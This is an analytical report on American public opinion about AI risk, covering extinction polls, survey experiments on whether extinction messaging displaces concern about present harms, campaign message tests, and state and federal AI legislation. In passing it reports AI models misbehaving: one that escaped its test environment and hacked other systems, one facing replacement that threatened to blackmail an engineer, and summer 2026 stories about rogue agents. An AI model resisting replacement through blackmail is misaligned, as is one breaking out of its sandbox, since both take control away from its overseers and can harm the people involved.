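Most of these samples have about 1,100 people and a margin of error of about 4 points, so a change from 36% to 37% is well within sampling error. The ten-point fall and the nine-point recovery are both too large to be due to chance. By spring 2026 Americans were about as concerned about extinction as they had been three years earlier, although headlines tend to suggest a steady rise.

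The timing and question order of YouGov's first poll could have raised its result, so YouGov ran a second poll a few days later to check, and the result was again 46%. The first poll came just after the open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Before the question about extinction, it asked whether AI would overtake human intelligence and then whether people supported a pause, in a question that mentioned the letter's fear of "profound risks". The second poll moved the pause question to the end, listed eight other possible causes of extinction alongside AI and let people answer that AI could not possibly end humanity. AI came fifth of the nine causes, behind nuclear weapons and world war (66% each), a pandemic (53%) and climate change (52%).

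In the second poll, only 43% of people were concerned about human extinction in general, but 46% were concerned about extinction caused by AI. Similarly, Blue Rose found that 52% were concerned that they or a relative would lose a job in the next year, and 56% were concerned that this would happen because of AI. Yet the general danger must be at least as likely as the specific one. Mentioning a cause evidently makes a danger easier to imagine. This shouldn't distort a trend, because the wording has the same effect every time, but such polls exaggerate how much people think about AI unprompted.

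Fear that AI will end humanity has also become more politically divided since 2023, because it has risen among liberals and barely changed among conservatives. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about this. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*.

Voters may be following their leaders. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that President Trump has resisted slowing AI development for fear of China gaining an advantage. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans think AI is developing too fast. In YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called the risks very serious. These figures fit the explanation, but each was measured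 only once, so they don't show that the parties have moved apart. Alternatively, liberals may have come to distrust AI companies.

### The open question

Another series of surveys doesn't mention AI in its question, since doing so could influence the answers. Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that tries to raise awareness of extinction risks, asks people to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It counts anyone who lists AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. The share was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

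In April 2023, 46% of Americans told YouGov they were concerned about extinction from AI, while 12% of the Observatory's respondents thought of AI unprompted. The Observatory's open question measures what comes to mind, not worry. Someone who listed AI third, after nuclear war and an asteroid, would count as aware even if she thought all three very unlikely.

Each survey had only 300 respondents. For a share p in a random sample of n people, the 95% margin of error is

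1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.34 and n = 300 this comes to 0.054, so the August figure could plausibly lie anywhere from about 29% to 39%. The December figure of 24% has a margin of 4.8 points. To judge the change between them, one has to combine the two errors:

1.96 × √(0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300 + 0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.072

Awareness very probably rose. The estimated increase is 10 points, but the true figure could be as low as 3 or as high as 17.

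The Observatory also concludes, more speculatively, that awareness is growing faster than in the previous two years. Measured awareness rose by about 1.25 points a month from December 2025 to August 2026, compared with 0.45 points a month over the 20 months before that. But the difference between the rates is only about 1.4 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation), and researchers usually want a ratio of about 2. The apparent acceleration could easily be due to chance, since a December result that was a few points too low would make the earlier rise look slower and the later one faster.

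The formula also assumes a random sample of Americans, but the Observatory recruited its respondents on Prolific, a website where people sign up to take paid studies. They probably spend more time online than average and may well know more about AI. If they always differ from the public in the same way, the level is wrong but the trend is still accurate. The trend will also be wrong if the mix of people on the site changes, or if more of them start using chatbots to write their answers, and no formula gives the size of that error. A fairly modest change in who takes part could produce a rise of 3 points, which is the low end of the range.

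The Observatory warns that some participants do not take the questions seriously, and it puts little weight on the exact figure of 34%. The upward trend is more believable because YouGov's larger samples also show concern rising after early 2025. The two series differ for 2023 and 2024, when YouGov's figure fell while the Observatory's rose slightly. Perhaps more people had heard of the idea but fewer of them found it frightening.

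### Did the summer of 2026 cause the rise?

Pollsters have linked the latest results to events of summer 2026. Quinnipiac University introduced its September poll by citing "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". That month, The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a poll taken after warnings from industry figures. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* also followed a week of such warnings. The Observatory guesses that faster progress in AI and the "rogue AI summer", with its media coverage, raised awareness.

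People may have been alarmed by reports of AI agents misbehaving or by warnings from prominent people, and these explanations don't separate the two. Fortune notes that even the leaders of companies building the most advanced models were calling for a slowdown. Because those leaders sell the product, their warnings might have reached voters who ignored the stories about rogue agents.

The timing fits but is weak evidence of a cause. The Observatory ran no survey between December 2025 and August 2026, so the whole ten-point change could have happened before the summer. YouGov's figure had already risen from 37% to 45% by April. Much other AI news also came out in the same months, including fights over data centers in the midterm election campaign.

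Conservatives saw the same incidents over the summer, and their concern in September was a point lower than in 2023. It may have fallen and recovered along with the national figure. But incidents alone don't easily explain why only liberals ended up more concerned than they started. More likely, people reacted differently to the same news depending on which politicians and media they trust.

Americans also did not become more pessimistic about AI in general over the summer. In Quinnipiac's polls, the share who saw more harm than good from AI in daily life was 55% in March and 53% in September. Stories about rogue agents could still have raised the fear of losing control in particular without changing this figure, since few people would expect a rogue agent to affect their daily lives.

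Another problem is that news organisations commission polls about extinction when it is in the news, so the results may reflect a temporary peak in concern. Concern was also high just after the 2023 letter, then fell by ten points within two years.

Interviewing the same people before and after an event would give better evidence. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes such a survey, in which 1,241 Americans answered both in February–March and in June–July 2026. The share who expected AI to affect the country negatively was 42% in the first round and 39% in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. Opposition to new data centers in their own area rose from 49% to 61%. A change in the sample cannot explain this rise, because most respondents were the same people in both rounds.

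The second round ended on 19 July, so it didn't cover the whole summer, and Annenberg didn't ask about extinction. A third round could include a question about which incidents and warnings people had heard about, to test whether concern rose most among those who had heard the most. There would still be some doubt about whether hearing about them raised concern, because people who are already worried about AI probably read more about it.

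### Which worries have grown

YouGov asked about the same 15 harms in March 2025 and in March–April 2026, which allows a comparison of their order. The average share of respondents who were very concerned rose from 45% to 49%, and the share rose for 13 of the 15 harms, all except job loss and crime.

| Harm | Very concerned, 2025 | Very concerned, 2026 | Rank of 15, 2025 | Rank of 15, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
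| Misleading deepfakes | 58% | 63% | 1 | 1 |
| Loss of privacy | 53% | 54% | 2 | 4 |
| Political propaganda | 52% | 56% | 3 | 3 |
| Replacement of human jobs | 48% | 45% | 4 (tied) | 11 |
| Less human oversight of decisions | 47% | 57% | 6 | 2 |
| Criminal activity | 40% | 39% | 13 | 14 |
| Worse mental health | 33% | 43% | 15 | 13 |

Most worries have grown together, but the middle of the list has changed order. In 2026 each respondent saw only ten of the harms, picked at random, so each harm received about 730 answers. With samples of that size, a change of less than about 6 points could be due to chance. Concern about human oversight and concern about mental health each rose by 10 points, which is hard to attribute to chance even though comparing 15 harms makes a large chance change more likely. Job loss fell seven places, mainly because other harms moved past it; its own score changed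 by only 3 points.

Job loss ranks much lower in YouGov's survey than in those by Anthropic and ABC News, where it came first and second. YouGov's list includes many social and political harms, and the ranking also depends on counting only people who are *very* concerned. When those who are somewhat concerned are included, job loss comes eighth. Job loss ranks near the top less consistently than the other two polls suggest.

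Including people who are "somewhat concerned" also changes the trend. On that broader measure, the average for the 15 harms was 75.7% in 2025 and 75.5% in 2026. Hardly anyone became newly concerned, but people who had been somewhat concerned became very concerned. Much of this change may have happened quickly, since by June 2025 the figures for deepfakes, dependence on technology, loss of creativity and loss of face-to-face contact were all within a point of their spring 2026 levels.

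Concern about extinction has grown but has not moved up the ranking. In YouGov's surveys, the share of people very concerned about it rose from 14% in 2025 to 18% in 2026, both far below the figure for the lowest of the 15 harms. YouGov asked about extinction in a separate question, so the comparison with those harms is rough. The loss of human oversight, which has risen to second place, may be the closest item on the list to the fear of losing control of AI. But some people probably had everyday decisions in mind, as with "human control" in the AP-NORC poll.

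Both lists predate the summer, so only a third poll with the same 15 harms could show whether the rogue-agent stories changed the public's ranking.

### Few voters put AI first

Demand for regulation has risen as concern has intensified. In YouGov's polls, 41% of Americans wanted AI to be "much more regulated" in both March 2024 and March 2025, and 48% did in spring 2026. This question is closer to the relative preference in Soroka and Wlezien's thermostat model than a question about worry is, but it doesn't measure whether people would change their vote over AI regulation.

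The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026 for *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026). It found that 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, while only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of voters thought extinction was likely but still left AI out of their top two.

The figures imply that about 2% of voters both expected extinction and put AI in their top two. Among those who expected extinction, then, the share giving AI that priority was

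2% ÷ 27% ≈ 7%

Among everyone else, the share was about 4% ÷ 73%, or 5% to 6%. Given the rounding, there may be no real difference. Voters who believe AI will probably end humanity seem scarcely more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

Lakshya Jain, who runs The Argument's polling, and a colleague, Kobe Yank-Jacobs, think the danger will stay theoretical to people until they see AI's effects in their own lives. Jain compares it with abortion, where polls gave little warning of how much Republicans would suffer until the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make AI salient. Voters may also see no way to act on the fear. Fortune reports that few Americans think either party has an advantage in handling AI, and voters who see no difference between the candidates on an issue have little reason to base their vote on it. Some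 of the 27% may also not firmly believe the answer they gave.

Early in 2026 Blue Rose ranked AI 29th of 39 issues by importance, but found that it had risen more over the previous year than any other issue. The firm studies which messages win votes for Democrats, so its clients have an interest in spotting new issues. Blue Rose explains the rise mostly in economic terms. In March 79% of respondents were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI, and in the firm's tests, videos that combined AI with economic populism helped Democrats more than videos on other topics.

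In October, a month before the midterms, Fortune reported that data centers had become a prominent issue in major races. That fits Annenberg's finding that opposition to them grew by 12 points in four months while people's general view of AI hardly changed. Data centers are much easier to campaign on locally than the risk of extinction, because each one is a specific building that needs planning approval and electricity, and voters can ask a candidate to stop it.

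## Experiments: does fear of extinction crowd out concern about present harms?

Between spring 2025 and spring 2026, YouGov's American respondents became more worried about extinction and about most near-term harms. This counts against the idea that one fear displaces the other, but doesn't refute it. A year of alarming news might have raised every worry at once, and concern about privacy might have risen further if nobody had mentioned extinction. An experiment can separate these effects. Researchers randomly choose who reads about extinction, so that the groups differ beforehand only by chance, and then ask everyone about the other harms.

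### Three experiments with news headlines

The most direct test comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. All were recruited through Prolific, the website that the Existential Risk Observatory also uses, and nobody took part twice.

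One group of participants saw five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group saw five about harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third saw five about AI's benefits. The control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news stories in the style of the New York Times so that the tone would be the same across groups.

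Participants in Study 1 rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" various problems. Hoes and Gilardi later suspected that this question mixed up how probable a harm is with how bad it would be, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 included all three questions, which they call capability, likelihood and impact.

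The extinction headlines made participants rate AI as more capable of causing an existential catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 points in Study 3. The table shows the headlines' effect on ratings of near-term harms.

| Question about near-term harms | Study and scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Approximate 95% interval | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
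| Capability | Study 1, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | 0.05 to 0.31 | below 0.005 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 to 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Capability | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | −0.11 to 0.39 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | Study 2, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 to 0.69 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | −0.18 to 0.32 | 0.71 |
| Impact | Study 2, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | −0.71 to −0.13 | 0.051 |
| Impact | Study 3, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | −0.18 to 0.40 | 0.67 |

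A p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, about three would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance. The adjusted p-values account for this, so they are much higher than the raw ones.

For these effects the article has p-values rather than intervals, but a rough interval follows from the effect and its raw p-value. The raw p-value for impact in Study 3 is 0.45, which corresponds to an effect 0.755 times its standard error. The standard error and the margin are then

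0.11 ÷ 0.755 ≈ 0.146

1.96 × 0.146 ≈ 0.29

and 0.11 plus or minus 0.29 gives the interval in the last row. Where the raw p-value rounds to 0.00, the table has the widest interval consistent with that. None of these intervals allows for the number of tests.

Six of the seven estimates are positive. In Study 3, the intervals rule out a fall of more than about 0.2 points on the ten-point scales, which is stronger evidence against crowding out than simply failing to find an effect. AI's perceived capability of causing extinction rose by 0.25 points, and its perceived capability of causing near-term harms also rose slightly. The intervals rule out a fall in the near-term rating large enough to offset the rise in the extinction rating.

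The exception is the perceived impact of near-term harms in Study 2, which fell by 0.42 points and narrowly missed significance after adjustment. This could be a contrast effect, in which a story about the end of humanity makes a biased hiring program seem less important but no less common. Study 3 was larger and found no such fall. The two estimates differ by 0.53 points, about 2.5 times the standard error of the difference, so chance is a rather unlikely explanation. The gap might reflect the sample, since half of Study 2's participants were British, or the procedure, since each of them rated only one statement about near-term harms while Study 3's participants rated all of them. A simple average of the two effects is about −0.16, with a range from −0.36 to 0.05, so a small drop in perceived impact is still possible.

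Crowding out can also mean that present harms lose ground relative to existential risks. In Study 1, the extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points and near-term harm by 0.18, which narrowed the gap by 0.1 points. The gap in Study 3 was much too wide for a change that small to matter. All four groups in that study rated near-term harms as clearly more likely than existential ones, and rated AI as more capable of causing near-term harms. They rated the two about equally on impact, which is odd if taken literally, because it makes human extinction no worse than misinformation. People may find it hard to rate something as large as extinction on a ten-point scale.

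### How far the result reaches

Some readers have treated the experiments as conclusive. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a commentary on the forum LessWrong, says of the distraction argument that "the claim simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not *automatically* come at the expense of alertness to present problems. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see chatbots as human, takes a similar view. On that reading, the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect in individuals but do not settle what happens to institutional agendas, funding and regulators' attention.

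The narrower reading is right because participants only read five headlines and answered questions in the same survey. The experiments can't show whether the effect lasts until the following week, or what happens to somebody who hears about extinction every few days for three years. With repeated exposure, the effect might wear off, or people might slowly come to think that "AI risk" means rogue superintelligence.

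The control group saw no headlines, so the main comparison is between reading about extinction and reading nothing. In a newspaper, however, a story about extinction may replace one about wrongful arrests. Testing the effect of that replacement would require comparing people who read about extinction with those who read about present harms.

Participants in these experiments also didn't have to give anything up. They could rate two risks highly, whereas a legislator with time for only one hearing on AI has to pick a subject. Studies 1 and 2 did include some questions closer to politics, such as rankings of harms and a petition for responsible AI development, and Study 2 also measured support for AI policies. But Hoes and Gilardi base their conclusion on the three ratings, which measure what people believe about AI rather than what they want done about it.

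### Which messages people find most compelling

When researchers make people choose between harms, extinction ranks low. In October 2025 Trippenbach and colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. There were three messages on each of six topics: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

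Their method, maximum difference scaling, avoids the problem that people rate everything highly. Each question shows four messages, and the respondent picks the most compelling and the least compelling. Everyone answered 15 questions, so each person saw each message about

15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3.3 times

and each message appeared roughly 3,500 times in the whole survey. A message's score depends on how often people pick it as most or least compelling. In the simplest version, one subtracts the "least" picks from the "most" picks and divides by the number of appearances. If people chose a message as most compelling 1,200 times and as least compelling 500 times, it would score

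(1,200 − 500) ÷ 3,500 = 0.2

Every question produces one "most" and one "least", so the average score across all the messages is about zero. The scores are therefore relative, and a message that everybody finds fairly persuasive will still score below zero if the others are slightly more persuasive.

Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also scored very well, and those about existential risk scored lowest. The three messages about children had similar scores, which suggests that the subject mattered more than the wording. Scores for the mental health messages varied more. One, about an AI that was a good therapist but made the speaker doubt what was real, pulled down the theme's average, while the other two averaged zero. With only three messages per theme, one clumsy sentence can lower a theme's rank by a place or two.

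Trippenbach and colleagues write in their abstract that existential risk performed worst "across all demographics", but their breakdown shows that it was worst or second worst in most groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. Such weapons are also a catastrophic risk, so the results count less against messages about catastrophic risk in general than against messages about extinction.

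The test can't show that one fear crowds out another, because people had to pick the most compelling of the four messages on each screen. Someone who picked a message about jobs might have rated all four as good reasons to sign a petition.

It also measures which messages people say are persuasive, not whether those messages lead them to act. Choosing a message on a screen takes a second, and people are not especially good at predicting what would get them to write to a politician. This is a particular problem for the winning theme, jobs. In focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared a great deal about jobs but seldom connected the danger to politics, because many thought it was up to them to retrain.

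Trippenbach and colleagues are advocates who hope that campaigns about everyday harms will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. They don't seem to have wished for their findings, since they write that early warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves. They suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and struggle with dangers unlike anything in their own lives, but admit that they have no direct experimental evidence of these mechanisms in the case of AI. Hoes and Gilardi's participants found extinction more plausible after reading about it, so they did not simply shut out the subject. Concern about extinction also rose in 2026, so a harm can evidently worry more people each year and still make a poor campaign message.

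Extinction also ranked last in a British trial, but a different message ranked first. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a LessWrong essay by a technology founder, describes a randomised study of 3,467 adults by Social Change Lab, a group that researches protest movements. On the study's index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, damage to relationships 38 and extinction 14. Trippenbach and colleagues tested no environmental messages, so environmental harms could not have ranked first in their trial. Job loss may also be less motivating in Britain than in the United States.

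The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) gives a different account of Social Change Lab's research, in which AI-enabled warfare caused the greatest concern. The two accounts could both be correct, because the harm that worries people most may not be the one they are readiest to act on. Both are second-hand, so the exact scores deserve little weight. In its funding proposal, Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, Social Change Lab promised evidence that AI safety campaigners could use immediately.

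More than a quarter of the participants in this trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, and anger was the only emotion that predicted whether people would act. This may partly explain why it is hard to get people to act on extinction risk, since it is easier to be angry with a company that is draining the local reservoir than with a future machine.

Campaigners can also combine the harms. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious ran focus groups of liberals and conservatives, who gave moment-by-moment reactions to messages about AI. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends a three-step story that opens with jobs, data centers, children and privacy, moves on to an OpenAI model that escaped its closed test environment and hacked others, and ends with future catastrophes. Men and women in both the liberal and conservative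 groups responded well to it. This is only weak evidence that the two kinds of worry can support each other, since a story that stopped after the first step might have done just as well.

### An hour of argument at Harvard

Kestin and Soares studied a much greater exposure than five headlines, the public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026 where the median estimate of the risk from AI rose from about 50% to about 70%. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns of extinction, was presenting a book he co-wrote, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who works in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and the audience had the last 13.

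The event was less persuasive than the jump in the median suggests. People chose from seven ranges instead of naming a figure, and the median answer moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. The mean rose by only about 6 points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people who answered both times, 54 gave the same answer, 29 gave a higher one and 6 gave a lower one.

The 15 people who had known a little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten self-described experts, none raised their estimate and two lowered it. It is fairly clear overall that people who already knew more shifted less, but two people are far too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing.

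This self-selected audience was unusual. Before the talk, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of voters in a 2023 national poll and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in a 2024 survey. Newcomers who choose to attend such a talk are probably more open to its message than those who don't.

The study also had no control group, so there is no way to separate the effect of the arguments from the effects of wanting to agree with the speaker or answering the same question twice. About 180 people attended, and 40 of those who filled in the first survey did not fill in the second. If some of them left unimpressed, the true shift was smaller.

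Kestin and Soares asked nothing about jobs, bias or any other near-term harm, so their results can't show whether fear of extinction crowds out concern about those harms. The results do suggest that an hour of argument can shift some people's views a good deal, so a crowding-out effect too small to detect after five headlines might be detectable after a whole evening. In a better version of the study, researchers would send half of a willing audience to a talk on an unrelated subject, ask both halves about a range of harms, and ask again a month later.

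### From fear to regulation and money

Evidence on whether fear of extinction changes what people want from government is thinner. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that support for government oversight of AI held up across several question wordings. The institute reports that the option with mandatory safeguards won all six forced choices put to 1,007 likely voters. The safeguards dealt explicitly with extreme risks, such as AI that creates biological weapons or evades human control. People will therefore support rules against catastrophe when a pollster offers them, but this doesn't show that fear is the reason. Support for human control in the AP-NORC poll didn't show that either.

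Another survey experiment, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), concerns the options for regulating AI. Before the experimental part began, respondents rated AI's risks and said whether AI needs regulation. Those answers can show whether worried people prefer different rules, but not the effect of making people more worried.

Results from other fields suggest that a change in attitude may not lead to action. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to change the attitudes and behaviour of 14,779 people, including getting them to sign real petitions and give money to charity. The chatbots had sizeable effects on behaviour, but the researchers found no evidence that these were correlated with the effects on attitudes. If the same holds for AI risk, Hoes and Gilardi's ratings and the message scores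 are poor guides to who would sign a petition or donate.

Climate research has found a similar gap between people's feelings and their donations. In *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), American parents read letters that an AI system had written in the voice of someone living in 2050. The letters increased the parents' empathy with the people of that time but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or donations to climate causes.

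None of these experiments measures how people would divide money between kinds of AI research, and no other experiment that does so has been found. None of them involved legislators or grant officers.

Such an experiment would not be hard to run. Climate researchers have long worried that people who hear about reflecting sunlight away from the Earth will do less to cut emissions. Schoenegger and Mintz-Woo (2024) tested this in *Moral hazards and solar radiation management*, using real money and a representative sample of 2,284 Americans. In an AI version, researchers could randomly assign people to read about extinction, present harms or an unrelated topic, then give each person $10 to split between a charity that studies biased or fraudulent uses of AI, a charity that studies catastrophic risk, and themselves.

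The third option, keeping some of the money, is essential because without it every extra dollar for one charity would have to come from the other, and the design itself would create the trade-off. Suppose the people who read about something unrelated give $3 to the first charity and $2 to the second, and keep $5. If those who read about extinction give $3 and $4, the first charity's share of donations falls from 60% to 43%, but it still receives $3. If they give $1 and $4, it receives two-thirds less.

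## Legislative records: do laws follow the public's ranking?

American state legislators introduced 1,208 bills on AI in 2025 and enacted 144, according to MultiState.ai's *2025 State of State AI Policy*. Only about one bill in eight became law, so the subjects of those laws are some evidence of what politicians put first. If laws followed the polls, many would cover jobs and privacy, and hardly any would cover AI escaping human control.

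### What the states passed

The laws match the polls on deepfakes. In 2025, 67 of the 144 new laws (46%) restricted deepfakes, far more than addressed any other use of AI, and misleading deepfakes ranked first of 15 harms in both of YouGov's surveys. But deepfakes are also easy to legislate against, because most of these laws punish the person who makes or spreads the fake and require little of AI companies. Only 28 of the 144 laws placed specific duties on private companies that develop or use AI. Another 22 applied only to government, and 27 imposed no duties on anyone, such as those that set up a study group.

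State laws match the public's priorities much less closely on privacy. Hayden (2026), in *Patchwork or Consensus?*, sorted 276 state laws from 2023 to 2025 by subject and found 82 on deepfakes, 24 on automated decisions in areas such as hiring and insurance, 10 on chatbots and only 5 on data privacy. Yet privacy was the area where Anthropic's respondents most wanted government involvement. The count exaggerates the gap somewhat, since many states protect personal data through general laws that don't mention AI.

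Hayden concludes that the state laws reflect a growing consensus among Americans about how to govern AI. Hayden infers what the public wants from what legislatures passed, so the conclusion may be true, but it isn't evidence of whether legislatures follow the public.

In 2026 state legislators turned to companion chatbots, programs that imitate a friend or partner. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counted 109 new AI laws by 1 July, compared with 121 by the same point in 2025. Legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. They had also passed at least six laws on health insurers' use of AI. Only Illinois had passed a new safety bill for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems.

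These totals are rough. Brennen's centre at New York University counts 159 AI laws for all of 2025, 15 more than MultiState.ai, presumably because the two define an AI law differently. Counting laws also gives a ban on one kind of fake image the same weight as a law that applies to every leading AI developer.

### What federal documents cover

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) examined 684 federal documents from January 2020 to January 2026, including laws, bills and executive orders. An AI model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had coded each document for 24 risks. A document counted as covering a risk in detail only if it described specific measures against that risk, typically in a paragraph or more.

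| Risk | Documents that mention it | Share of 684 | Documents with detailed measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on AI systems and security flaws | 332 | 49% | 73 |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 37% | 41 |
| Loss of privacy | 184 | 27% | 48 |
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 160 | 23% | 62 |
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 130 | 19% | 50 |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 112 | 16% | 48 |
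| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 6% | 10 |
| Inequality and worse jobs | 36 | 5% | 7 |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2% | 0 |

Job loss is the public's most consistent concern and rogue AI is near the bottom of its list, but the two get similarly little attention in the documents. Competitive dynamics, the expert concern most clearly missing from the public's list, appears in seven times as many documents as inequality and jobs, so in this respect the documents look more like the experts' ranking. But some of the 251 documents may only be about beating China. MIT, which runs the coding project, warns that the model tends to find too many risks in documents that use governance language.

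Hung and colleagues suggest that officials write most about risks that fit an existing regulatory category, such as security or privacy. Harms to workers are spread across the economy, and no single agency is clearly responsible for them. Hung and colleagues' collection also leaves out general laws that apply to AI. A worker who loses her job to a chatbot can still claim unemployment insurance, so the gap in protection is smaller than it appears from the table.

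### Two Californian laws from the same week

In September 2025 the California Assembly passed two AI bills within two days of each other. SB 243, on companion chatbots, passed by 59 votes to 1 (California Legislature, 2025), and SB 53, on catastrophic risk from frontier models, passed by 59 to 7 (LegiScan, *CA SB53*).

According to Tech Policy Press, SB 243 requires companies to tell users that an AI companion isn't a real person, direct people who mention suicide or self-harm to sources of help, and take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit material from minors. The bill's author, State Senator Steve Padilla, campaigned with Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide after forming an attachment to a chatbot. In its analysis of the bill, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described that death, several similar cases, and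 research on chatbots that flatter their users, but cited no opinion poll.

Supporters of SB 243 did use a survey, but it measured teenagers' behaviour rather than how voters rank the harm. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, had asked 1,060 teenagers about AI companions and found that 72% had used one, Government Technology reported. That figure indicates how many children a law might protect.

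Incidents explain this law better than public pressure does. The state Senate passed the bill on 3 June 2025, almost three months before the reports of suicides that preceded the jump in searches for "AI regulation". Senators evidently didn't wait for public interest, though they may have expected it, since Setzer's death had been in the newspapers since October 2024. Senator Steve Padilla's office says he wrote to every legislator in late August about another teenager, Adam Raine.

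No comparable tragedy prompted SB 53. It requires AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful supervision, or evading control. Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and may not punish employees who report such dangers.

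The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the case for SB 53 from expert reports and laboratory tests, including one in which a model about to be replaced threatened to blackmail an engineer. It also cited the 2023 extinction statement, but again no opinion poll. State Senator Scott Wiener wrote the bill, and its sponsors were two AI safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, and an economic security group.

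Support for SB 53 extended far beyond people who worry about extinction, and included the state's labour federation, Common Sense Media and Mothers Against Media Addiction. KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reports that more than 20 technology and youth groups wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom, arguing that children would be safer today if social media had started with guardrails like the bill's. The groups were using child safety, a popular cause, to promote a law about a harm that few voters rank first.

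Encode, in turn, supports SB 1119, Padilla's 2026 bill to strengthen the chatbot rules, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. At least for these groups, work on catastrophic risk did not replace work on child safety.

### Newsom signed the milder bills

Each of the two laws had a stricter counterpart that Newsom vetoed.

| Bill | Harm | Main requirements | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
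| SB 1047 (2024) | Catastrophic risk | Risk assessment before release, a way to shut models down, outside audits | Vetoed |
| SB 53 (2025) | Catastrophic risk | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Signed |
| AB 1064 (2025) | Harm to children | No companion chatbots for minors unless harm is not foreseeable | Vetoed |
| SB 243 (2025) | Self-harm and harm to children | Disclosure, suicide protocols, limits on sexual content | Signed |

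How much each bill demanded of companies perfectly predicts Newsom's decisions, but the kind of harm it addressed doesn't predict them at all. He vetoed AB 1064 even though its cause, child safety, is far more popular than preventing extinction. However, these are only four decisions by one governor.

Industry lobbying is the obvious explanation for the veto, but Newsom may simply have agreed with the technology companies' objections. Common Sense Media, which sponsored AB 1064, blamed a "relentless multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" in *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids' AI Safety Legislation* (2025), but as the losing side it had an incentive to blame money. The companies said the bill was so broad that it would take useful tutoring programs away from children, Newsday reported.

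The changes to the bills that became law are better evidence of industry influence, because the legislature's documents list many of them. To meet opponents' concerns, Wiener and his colleagues removed outside audits from SB 53 and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. Tech Policy Press reported that SB 243 gained exemptions for video games and smart speakers, and that Common Sense Media and other advocates withdrew their support just before the final vote. Lobbying seems to have affected what these laws require more than which harms they address.

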